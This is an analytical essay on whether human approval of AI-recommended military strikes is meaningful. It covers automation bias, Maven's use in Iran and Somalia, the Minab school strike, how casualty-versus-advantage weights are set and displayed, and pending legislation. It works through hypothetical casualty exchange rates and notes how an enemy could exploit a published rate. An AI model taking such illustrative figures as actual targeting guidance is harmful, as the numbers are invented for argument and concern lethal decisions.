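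The time an approver needs depends on what they already know. An officer who has watched a house through a drone camera all night may need 20 seconds to judge a strike on it, while one who first learns of the house from the screen may need an hour. A compulsory waiting period would be little evidence that an officer had considered a proposal, because the officer could sit through it without thinking. Workload is a better indication of whether officers have time to consider each proposal. An officer with 200 proposals to review in a ten-hour shift has an average of three minutes for each, and spending half an hour on one doubtful case uses up the time for ten.

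An approver who can check a recommendation only against the system's own data may find inconsistencies but will miss errors in the data. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the map, the target description and the casualty estimate will all agree. The approver needs another source, such as a recent photograph or a call to someone who knows the street, because an analyst who confirms the label by looking it up in the same database adds no new information.

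Commanders can understand the assumptions without understanding the software. They rely on radar without knowing how its electronics work, and nobody thinks this makes their orders a formality. But they do need to know what would make the output wrong. The colonel does not need the formula behind the casualty estimate of 4, but should know that it assumes a normal evening and leaves out the water supply. Knowing this, the colonel can ask whether there is a wedding in the building tonight.

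Most approvers are formally allowed to refuse, but refusing is harder for some than for others. If approval takes one click and refusal takes a written explanation to a superior who wants more targets, officers will save their refusals for the worst proposals. An officer may also sincerely agree with a strike without knowing that a superior would have ordered it anyway. That judgement is genuine, but it protects nobody because refusing would not have stopped the strike.

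Responsibility gives an approver a reason to use the time and information available, but it cannot make up for a lack of either. An army could hold one officer answerable for 500 strikes a day and so have someone to punish, but that officer would not have had time to weigh each strike. Responsibility also weakens when people share it. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all sign the proposal, each may assume that one of the others has checked the building.

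### The approver who always agrees

An officer who has approved 100 recommendations in a row may have judged each one carefully rather than treated approval as a formality, since all 100 may have been good. If 2 per cent of the system's recommendations are bad and the errors are independent, the chance of 100 good ones in a row is 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13 per cent. Even an officer who would catch every bad recommendation will therefore sometimes approve 100 in a row. An officer who refuses a tenth of recommendations at random will look more independent without having judged any of them.

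An officer's approval is a decision only if the officer would reject a bad proposal. An army could test this by planting faulty proposals among the real ones, with a safeguard to prevent any strike from following. If an officer stops 45 of 50 planted proposals, the officer's approval of the real ones is some evidence that they are sound, but if the officer stops only 3, it is very little evidence, even if the real proposals happen to be good.

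This works best for factual faults, such as a clinic labelled as a depot. Testing how people weigh harm against military advantage is harder, because trained people disagree widely about what is excessive. But testers could still plant extreme cases that hardly any reasonable commander would approve, such as a strike on a broken-down lorry that is expected to kill 40 people.

### Too much trust and too little

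Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) distinguishes two forms. In an error of commission, a person acts on wrong advice, as when a colonel accepts a false "military" label. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when a colonel does not look for civilians because no warning appeared.

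The opposite mistake is undue distrust, which researchers call algorithm aversion. People reject a machine's advice in favour of their own judgement, sometimes even when they have evidence that the machine is more reliable. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the American warship *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 and killed 290 people. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Training officers only to doubt machines could cause more such errors.

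Agreeing with a machine is not in itself a bias. Suppose a system identifies 95 of 100 targets correctly and an officer working alone identifies 85. If the officer always defers to the system, there are 5 errors instead of 15, but the officer's approval adds no protection. Approval adds protection only if the officer corrects more errors than they introduce. If the officer catches 3 of the system's 5 errors but wrongly overrules 6 correct identifications, the total rises from 5 errors to 8.

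Better systems may make approval more of a formality. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which reported that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Total errors may still fall. If a system makes 10 errors in 100 cases and the approver catches half, 5 get through, whereas a better system that makes 2 errors lets through only 2 even if the approver catches none. One could reasonably prefer the better system, provided nobody counts the approver as a safeguard.

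### Cadets, aircraft and bad advice

Kahn and colleagues report what they call the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. In May 2025 they surveyed 236 of the 529 West Point cadets whom the course director had invited by email. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. To make the groups more alike, they included only people from the public who had attended university and were 25 or younger.

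Participants looked at an aircraft's wings and tail and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds, they then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, whether that source had been tested extensively or was still being tested, and whether the advice was right. In a control condition, participants received no advice.

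| Measure | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of following AI advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Counted as rejecting correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as the public. Part of this gap may come from skill. With two possible answers, 52 per cent is barely better than chance, and someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart has good reason to take advice. However, the gap remained in the estimates of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent, which adjust for practice scores, age, sex and experience with AI.

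The figures for distrust are less convincing. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the 229 rejections they count for cadets in the easier rounds almost certainly include many rounds in which the cadet already agreed with the AI and had no reason to switch. The cadets had AI advice in 516 of these rounds, and it should have been right in about 258. They could reject correct advice only when their first answer was wrong, which would have happened in only about 60 of those 258 rounds if they were as accurate as in practice.

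The most encouraging result is that the cadets changed their answers more often when the source had undergone extensive testing (8.5 per cent of rounds) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). Whether the source was an AI or a person made no clear difference. An approver should give more weight to a source with a better record, as the cadets did.

West Point teaches its cadets about AI, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this helped, though they say they cannot prove it. The cadets also differed from the public in other ways, and they took the test three years later, after AI tools had become common. The experiment could not detect errors of omission. Judging ten aircraft in a 12-minute survey also differs greatly from reviewing the hundredth strike of a shift, and no participant had to say how many civilian deaths would be too many.

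### What judges do with risk scores

Courts offer evidence from real decisions. In the study of a court risk tool mentioned earlier, judges departed from about three in ten recommendations.

In 2011, Kentucky required judges to consider risk scores when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. Stevenson (2018), in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action*, examined more than a million criminal cases there and found that judges changed how they set bail, but releases rose only slightly, and even these changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. The default for low- and moderate-risk defendants was release without a cash payment, so judges who required cash were overriding the default with a harsher condition. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that judges did this more often to moderate-risk Black defendants than to similar white defendants.

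People who often override a score do not necessarily have good judgement. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, found that 90 per cent of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, and seemed to make more use of relevant information it lacked and to react less to striking events. This supports the condition of independent information, since a right to refuse helps only if the approver has something to base a refusal on.

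Overrides in war may not lean in the same direction. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime may face public blame, while few people notice a defendant who stayed in jail needlessly, so judges have a reason to err towards detention. For an officer, the visible mistake may be sparing a rocket launcher that later kills soldiers, while nobody may count the civilians who die in a needless strike. Officers could therefore err towards attacking.

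### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. The US military used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines data from satellites, drones, radar and intelligence reports to identify possible targets. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that, with Maven's help, the attackers struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. Hudson writes that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes. The military also used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, and together the two systems suggested coordinates and ranked targets.

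A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the people approving them could have had longer to decide on each one. If 20 officers shared the approvals around the clock, each would have had about 29 minutes per target. Planners may also have prepared and reviewed many of the targets months earlier, as one would expect for the opening day of a planned war. To work out how long an approval took, outsiders would need to know how many people gave approvals and when they first saw each file, and none of the public accounts includes this information.

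There are still good reasons to worry about pace. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that, before the war, a US Army corps using Maven needed only 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Most of those 2,000 were surely not approvers, but some might have noticed an error. Steven Feldstein, a former US official now at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" window to review the intelligence. He added that design flaws can cause outsized problems when a machine does so much of the work of turning intelligence into recommendations. *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control when AI leaves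 less time to intervene.

These are informed judgements rather than measurements. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) likewise argues from law and from the reports about Gaza that speed, system errors and cognitive bias can distort oversight. This argument explains how approval could become a formality, but how often this happened in Iran is still unknown.

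### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh girls' school in Minab, in southern Iran. Frankel (2026) reported in the Associated Press article *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* that it was the deadliest reported strike of the war. O'Connor gives the toll as 156 civilians, including 120 children. Hudson reports that Iranian authorities have given totals from 155 to more than 175.

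Accounts of the cause differ in emphasis. O'Connor writes that press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) reported in September that a Pentagon investigation had found that both outdated intelligence and AI-assisted targeting contributed. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. Hudson stresses that nobody has disclosed AI's exact role. He points out that the school stood next to a military compound, had a public website and was visible in satellite images.

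All of these accounts could be true. Software can process an outdated record as designed, so Palantir may be right about the software, and its critics may be right that people relied on it too much. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would have to reveal what its database contained about the building that day, who or what proposed it as a target, and whether the approver saw any of the warnings.

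The US military already had a safeguard against this kind of mistake. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2015 instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency keeps a database of schools and other protected sites, and each regional command maintains a list of places its forces must not strike without further steps. If the school was missing from the list, an approver would have needed information from another source to catch the error. If it was on the list and the strike still went ahead, the approval process failed.

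Hudson writes that an initial inquiry concluded that US forces were likely responsible. A further investigation began in March, and investigators interviewed service members, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The article also relays a CNN report that the military had delayed a review of the intelligence. Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* that members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July. The Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, when O'Connor's article appeared, so outsiders cannot check Outlook India's account of what the investigation found.

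### Somalia before and after Maven

One disaster cannot show whether AI makes strikes more or less harmful on average. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, tried to answer that question for Somalia using records from the monitoring group Airwars. The Intercept published the same analysis as *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. According to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, US forces in Somalia began using Maven's computer vision, which detects people and vehicles in images and video, in December 2017. Shabibi compared the two years before and after that date. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the figures summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

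| Measure | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mainly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for about 19. The share of strikes with civilian casualties rose from about 9 in 64 to at least 31 in 153, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

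AI might have contributed to the number of strikes by finding more targets, but the rules for strikes had also changed, and that alone could have produced the whole pattern. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", where strikes no longer had to meet an earlier standard of near certainty. Maven's integration lead told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than Iraq, Syria or Afghanistan.

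The comparison also covers every alleged strike in each period, whether or not AI played a part, because the number of strikes that used Maven is classified. Shabibi rightly concludes only that there is no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The headlines put the introduction of AI beside the rise in deaths, which could suggest that AI caused the rise, but the data cannot support that conclusion. The data also don't rule out that Maven prevented some deaths, since nobody knows how many civilians would have died under the looser rules without it. A better test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months, under the same rules and against similar targets.

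### Mistaken targets and mistaken weighing

A strike can kill civilians unlawfully or needlessly for different reasons. The attackers may be wrong about what the target is, wrong about who is near it, or right about both and still accept excessive harm. Only the last is a failure to weigh harm against military advantage.

If the reports about Minab are right, the attackers mistook a school for part of a military compound. Nobody would have weighed the lives of 120 children against the value of the compound, because the casualty estimate would have left out the people inside the target. Changing the exchange rate or the cut-off value would not have saved them. In the 2017 Mosul strike, the planners correctly identified the snipers but misjudged who else was in the building.

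Shabibi describes another likely misidentification. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Two of the three men inside died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm workers going home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim. If he is right, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the error was treating it as hostile.

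There may have been no casualty estimate to weigh in that case either. The attack came from helicopters, and the 2015 instruction requires no formal estimate for guns and rockets of up to 105 millimetres fired directly from aircraft. Shabibi does not say which weapon the helicopters used. The proportionality rule still applies to weapons exempt from the estimate, but the commander has to apply it without one.

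The Joint Staff said in 2015 that most collateral damage incidents come from misidentified targets. That fits this record, although the statement gives no figures and predates Maven. It does not show that commanders usually weigh harm well, because cases of poor weighing seldom become "incidents". An investigator can prove that a building was a school, but where everyone knew the facts and a commander accepted 12 deaths, the investigator may find only a judgement that others would have made differently.

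Misidentifications are still good evidence about approval, because an approver who has no time to discover that a building is a school also has no time to weigh the value tradeoff. Checking what the target is should be one of the approver's easier tasks, since a second source can often supply the answer.

### Testing the claim that a human decides

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March 2026 that AI tools help leaders "cut through the noise" and decide faster than the enemy can react. In June, The Next Web reported that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what role, if any, Claude played in the Minab strike. The Israeli military says something similar about its own systems. Kahn and colleagues, citing The Washington Post, think early reports that officers had only seconds to review Lavender's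 targets were probably wrong, and that the real issue was how much uncertainty commanders had chosen to accept.

These replies should be tested fairly. If approvers really study each proposal, the militaries have records that could show it, and they could publish summaries of them without revealing individual targets.

| Claim | Evidence that would test it |
|---|---|
| Approvers have enough time | Minutes spent on each file, with the number of approvers on duty |
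| They check the recommendation | Which sources they opened besides the recommendation itself |
| They are free to refuse | How often they refused, why, and whether a superior then approved the strike |
| They catch errors | The share of planted faulty proposals that they stopped, on busy and quiet days |
| The software reduces harm | Investigated casualties from comparable strikes with and without it |

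No single row would be enough to show whether approval is a decision or a formality. An officer can leave a file open for half an hour while doing something else, and a low refusal rate may mean only that the staff had already removed the bad proposals. But if approvers stopped 90 per cent of planted errors on quiet days and 30 per cent on busy days, an army would know that it was approving strikes faster than its officers could judge them.

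Larry Lewis, who co-wrote the 2018 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, told O'Connor that, in his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI that merely copies current practice can speed up such errors. He thinks whether a person or a machine decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". He also said that militaries rarely ask for tools to prevent civilian harm, and so do not get them.

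US airstrikes in Somalia have become harder for outsiders to check. US Africa Command has announced at least 104 airstrikes there this year, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026), but in 2025 it stopped sharing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm.

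## Who should set the weights, and how recommendations should be shown

Checks after a strike come too late for the people in the building in the colonel's case, so what the colonel sees beforehand also matters. Under the three main proposals, software could supply facts and leave all the weighing to people, apply weights that an accountable authority has openly set, or warn against strikes without ever recommending one. The rocket launcher strike is a fair test of all three. Striking this evening has a casualty estimate of 4 and a 90 per cent chance of success. Striking tomorrow morning has a casualty estimate of 1 and a 60 per cent chance of success. Either strike would probably cut off water to 4,000 people.

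### Facts from the machine, weighing by people

Zhou, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, and Greipl, a researcher at the Geneva Academy, argue that a system's output may inform a legal decision about using force but must not replace a person's judgement. They think AI works well on tasks with a clear mathematical goal, such as choosing a weapon, but badly on the contextual evaluations that the law requires. They urge particular caution with software that recommends a course of action. Dorsey wants militaries to build pauses for legal judgement into the targeting process, and to train commanders by comparing past cases instead of teaching them numerical thresholds.

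The case for this proposal holds even if people are no better at weighing than machines, because the law gives people the duty to weigh, and a person who has to do it may notice something the designers left out. Without a recommendation, the colonel would have to ask what destroying the launchers is worth.

Software can supply facts without using an exchange rate, but someone still has to make value choices about which facts to show and how. Suppose the software considers 24 starting times and three bombs, which makes 72 possible strikes. It can discard any strike that another beats on both casualties and chance of success, but that might still leave 15, too many to study in ten minutes. Someone has to choose which three to show. A designer could space them evenly between the fewest casualties and the best chance of success, which is fairly neutral, but would still have to decide whether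 to show the loss of water as the number of people affected (4,000), as a forecast of illnesses, or not at all.

The facts may also be wrong. In early tests, Maven correctly identified tanks 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, and its accuracy fell to 30 per cent in snow, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026). Current systems may be much better, but an approver needs to know how accurate they have been.

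Zhou and Greipl do think software could help by recommending weapons and methods that minimise incidental civilian harm. If two bombs are equally likely to destroy the launchers, choosing the one with the lower casualty estimate requires no exchange rate. But if the smaller bomb lowers the chance of success from 90 to 85 per cent, the software again has to weigh casualties against success.

### A rate that somebody signs

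Any software that recommends strikes contains weights. The case for making them explicit is that a minister or senior general should set them, because a programmer lacks the authority. Officers would then share one standard, which lawyers could challenge in advance.

Suppose the defence minister decides that destroying the three launchers is worth at most 6 casualties. Leaving aside the effects on the water supply, the software recommends the morning strike. If the minister had chosen 12, it would recommend the evening strike. A colonel who disagrees with the number knows whose decision to challenge. But the minister chose it without knowing about the water pumps, or whether the group plans to fire the rockets tonight, so a binding rate would replace the judgement that the law requires for each attack. A rate that officers could depart from if they gave reasons would be easier to defend,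 though it could still pull their judgements towards it.

A state would probably not publish its rate. An enemy who knew that the launchers were worth 6 casualties could work out that a strike with a 90 per cent chance of success is worth 5.4. The enemy could then block the recommendation by moving enough civilians next to the launchers to raise the casualty estimate to 6. A published rate would also help prosecutors and enemy propagandists. Most of what the public knows about numerical limits in Iraq and Gaza came from former officials and anonymous officers. None of the US proposals that Just Security describes would require disclosure of a rate.

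A government could instead show the rate to a parliamentary committee in secret and publish it after the war. This would preserve some accountability, although the civilians at risk would still have no say. The committee would need the power to change the rate and enough technical help to notice if the staff inflated the military advantage scores.

### Software that may only object

The third proposal relies on the difference in harm between a needless warning, which usually causes a delay of a few minutes, and a bad recommendation, which can get people killed. A delay can also let the group fire its rockets at a town. Still, warnings suit what software may do well, which is to detect that something is missing from a crowded screen.

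Zhou and Greipl want militaries to invest in tools designed specifically to protect civilians, which they say are largely lacking. Their examples include tools that map how infrastructure is connected and tools that recognise the emblems marking protected people and places. The first could warn the colonel that the transformer powers the water pumps. The second might have helped in April 2024, when Israeli forces struck a visibly marked World Central Kitchen aid convoy. An article in Just Security on protected emblems recalls that strike and one in Kabul in August 2021, when a US drone killed ten civilians, seven of them children. One of the ten was an aid worker who had loaded water jugs into his car, and emblem recognition couldn't have helped him because he wasn't displaying an emblem.

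Software could also flag the evening strike because the morning strike has a lower casualty estimate. But almost every strike has a less harmful alternative, even if that alternative is not attacking. To avoid flagging every strike, the software needs a rule for how much success is worth giving up to reduce harm, which is again an exchange rate. If it flags every option except one, it has in effect recommended that one.

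Officers could also take the software's silence as approval. Suppose 10 of every 100 proposals contain a serious factual fault, such as a clinic missing from the map, and the colonel alone would find 5 of them. If the software finds 8, only 2 get through even if the colonel stops looking. If it finds only 4 and the colonel stops looking, 6 get through, compared with 5 if there were no software. Treating silence as approval does the most damage when the software is less reliable than the officer using it. The errors of omission that Kahn and colleagues describe are of this kind, although nobody appears to have measured them in strike approvals.

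A designer could reduce the problem by never leaving the space for warnings blank. The screen could list what the software checked, such as protected sites and power lines, and what it could not check, such as who is in the building tonight.

### Changing the colonel's screen

Several design measures could help under more than one of these proposals. One is for the colonel to record, before seeing the casualty estimate, how many casualties destroying the launchers could justify and why. The experiments on lawyers and pathologists suggest that this would only partly prevent anchoring.

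The written judgement also helps reviewers. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian research institute CIGI, proposes that operators, commanders and legal advisers document their decisions in a form independent reviewers can use. A reviewer could then question any approval that exceeded the officer's own limit. Officers might protect themselves by always writing a limit of 30, but reviewers would easily notice a limit that never varied with the target.

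Replacing the estimate of 4 with a range, such as 2 to 9, would show the colonel how uncertain the estimate is. Friedman's experiments give some indirect support for this, though he did not test casualty ranges. But a range makes the cut-off harder to apply. If the cut-off is 5, someone must decide whether to compare it with the middle or the top of the range, and using the top would send this strike to the general.

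The software could also show how its recommendation changes with the weights. Suppose it multiplies the value of destroying the launchers by the chance of success, then subtracts the expected casualties and a penalty for the loss of water. For simplicity, assume that either strike would certainly destroy the transformer.

| Value of destroying the launchers | Loss of water ignored | Loss of water counted as 5 casualties | Loss of water counted as 10 casualties |
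|---|---|---|---|
| 6 casualties | Morning | No strike | No strike |
| 12 casualties | Evening | Evening | No strike |
| 20 casualties | Evening | Evening | Evening |

The colonel can see that the recommendation depends on two judgements that no sensor can make. An officer who thinks the launchers are worth 12 casualties would next want to find out how long the pumps would be out of action. Officers may mistakenly count the cells as votes. Five of the nine favour the evening, but that count depends on which rows and columns the designer chose. Nobody appears to have tested such a display on officers, so its benefit is an inference.

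The screen could also show more alternatives, such as using a smaller bomb aimed away from the transformer. Another is to have the army bring in water tankers before the strike, though software built to choose weapons might never suggest it. The best argument for listing alternatives is that the law requires commanders to choose the least harmful feasible method. But we lack evidence that a longer list improves strike decisions, and too many options could distract the colonel from the few that matter.

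Of these measures, only inserting faulty proposals as tests directly shows whether approvers are paying attention. If one proposal in 50 is a test, an officer who reviews 200 in a shift sees four, so collecting 50 results takes about 13 shifts. Officers must also not come to assume that an alarming proposal is a test. No military appears to have published results from such tests on strike approvals.

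### What the extra steps would cost

Suppose an approving officer takes one minute to write down a limit, three to read the range, the table of weights and the alternatives, and four to check the target against another source. At eight minutes per proposal, the officer can review 75 proposals in a ten-hour shift, compared with 200 at three minutes. Zhou and Greipl recommend both this kind of cross-check and enough time to think.

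This would require only a modest number of extra staff. The monitoring group Airwars counted 17,000 US and Israeli targets in Iran over 40 days, according to Just Security, or 425 a day. Spending eight minutes on each would take about 57 hours of work a day, or six officers on ten-hour shifts. Even an hour on each would require only 43 officers, far fewer than the 2,000 people in the targeting cell of 2003. The officers would need the right rank and training, but a large military should be able to provide that many.

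Delay is a more serious problem. An eight-minute review is useless if the group will fire in two minutes. A force could allow a shorter procedure for emergencies and require the full one for strikes it planned in advance. But people under pressure may call too many strikes emergencies, and the Mosul strike of 2017 showed how much a hurried approval can miss. Because attention is also limited, an officer on the fiftieth form may enter a limit as automatically as others press "approve". A force should therefore adopt only the steps that tests show to be useful.

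### Learning from what happened

Ranges and casualty estimates can improve only if investigators find out what earlier strikes did. Comparing their findings with the original estimates can yield a correction for later ones. Suppose the estimates for 100 night strikes on blocks of flats totalled 250 casualties, but investigators found 400, or 1.6 times as many. If the same correction applied to the colonel's evening strike, its estimate would rise from 4 to 6.4, and the decision would go to the general.

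The correction factor depends on how investigators choose and examine strikes. It may be too high if they visit only places where families have complained, or too low if they rely on aerial video, which can miss people under the rubble. Dorsey recommends measuring the same kinds of harm before and after an attack. Otherwise, an estimate of deaths and injuries may be compared with a finding that covers only deaths.

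If a database records zero casualties whenever nobody investigates, software trained on it will underestimate the casualties from strikes. Even accurate records can correct only the casualty forecast, not the judgement of what is excessive.

The United States had a programme that could have supplied such records. The Lieber Institute's *The New U.S. Department of Defense Instruction on Civilian Harm Mitigation* (2023) describes how Lloyd Austin, then defense secretary, approved an action plan on civilian harm in August 2022 and a standing instruction, DoDI 3000.17, in December 2023. According to Just Security, the resulting procedures should have helped commanders understand the civilian environment, reduce risks before an attack, assess and respond to harm afterwards, and use the lessons in later operations. A Civilian Protection Center of Excellence supported this work, and a federal statute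 requires it to report on its activities. The Department of War's *Strengthening U.S. Military Operations* is its report for October 2023 to September 2024.

The rules still exist in 2026, but Just Security reports that the programme's resources have fallen drastically since early 2025, including those for assessing harm and reviewing operations. An unnamed defense official told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that the administration sought to close the centre but needs Congress to change the law first. The cuts came as the US military was using AI on a much larger scale, when checking estimates against outcomes would have been most useful.

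Britain has a similar gap. In *Autonomous military targeting*, written for the charity Action on Armed Violence, Overton (2026) criticises the defence ministry for failing to record civilian harm while it plans for more autonomous targeting.

### Which rules reach a system that only recommends

In May and June 2026, US senators introduced at least six bills on military AI. Just Security's comparison shows that several would affect recommendations:

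- Adam Schiff's bill would require operators to assess a system's outputs for compliance with the law, and would make a designated commander accountable for each engagement or class of engagements.
- Kirsten Gillibrand's would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for further review.
- Mark Kelly's would require the military to keep records of targeting decisions.
- A bill by Kelly and Tom Cotton would have the Defense Department study how AI affects the skills and performance of the people who use it.

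Elissa Slotkin's bill mainly bans three uses: nuclear launch, certain surveillance inside the United States, and lethal force by autonomous weapons without human judgement. It would not affect the colonel's software. None of the bills specifies how much time, information or independence an approver needs, and none systematically requires an assessment of the harm a particular AI system might cause to civilians.

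Some of these ideas are now in the annual defence bill. Cooper and Burke noted in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026) that by mid-October the full House had passed its version and the Senate Armed Services Committee had passed another. Negotiators from both chambers must agree on a single text before it can become law.

| Proposal | Does it reach systems that only recommend? |
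|---|---|
| Senate defence bill, section 1647 | Partly. It covers AI used in targeting, but its definition of human responsibility suits weapons better |
| House defence bill, section 1524 | Yes, explicitly, but the Pentagon would write the detailed requirements |
| UN drafting process on autonomous weapons | Not under the working definition |

The Senate bill would require training in how to question or override a system's outputs, and a repository of AI failures, both of which are useful for decision support. But the bill defines human responsibility partly as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate the use of force by the system". Software that only recommends never uses force, so a commander can meet that part of the definition by not acting on the recommendation. The rest is harder to meet in ten seconds, because it requires the commander to understand the context and ensure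 compliance with the law.

The House bill is clearer. It would make the Pentagon update Directive 3000.09, its policy on autonomous weapons, to include AI systems intended to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions about force. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*, Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called revising the directive to cover mission planning a "big change." The update would have to address testing, training, human intervention and records that auditors can trace. It could also require the Pentagon to document who set a system's weights, but Just Security's summary doesn't show that it must.

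Congress can also demand answers without passing a law. *Questions for Congress* (Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn, 2026) proposes questions for Defense Department officials about AI in targeting and the safeguards against civilian harm. Congress can ask such questions about recommendation systems immediately, but officials may answer vaguely or only in secret. Requests for refusal rates and the results of planted tests would be harder to deflect than a question about whether a human remains in control.

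The international process is narrower. On 21 November 2026, the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to spend two years drafting an instrument on lethal autonomous weapons. Some countries objected to the word "negotiate", so the parties settled on "elaborate", according to The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). They have not agreed on whether the instrument will be binding.

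The UN expert group's working definition, in GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target without intervention. In a United Nations transcript of a September 2026 session, Nigeria's delegate took this to mean intervention by the system's operator. The group adopted its report that month, but EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?"

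The colonel's software is not an autonomous weapon under that definition, because it waits for the colonel's approval. It would probably stay outside the definition even if the colonel approved every strike within two seconds. An instrument based on this wording would give developers a reason to keep an approver in the process, but not to make the approval meaningful. A broader UN forum on military uses of AI, described in *AI in the Military Domain* (Vestner and Cleobury, 2026), could take up decision support separately. States need not wait for either process. Zhou and Greipl suggest that states conduct legal reviews of all AI decision support systems that contribute to decisions to use force, at least as a matter of policy.
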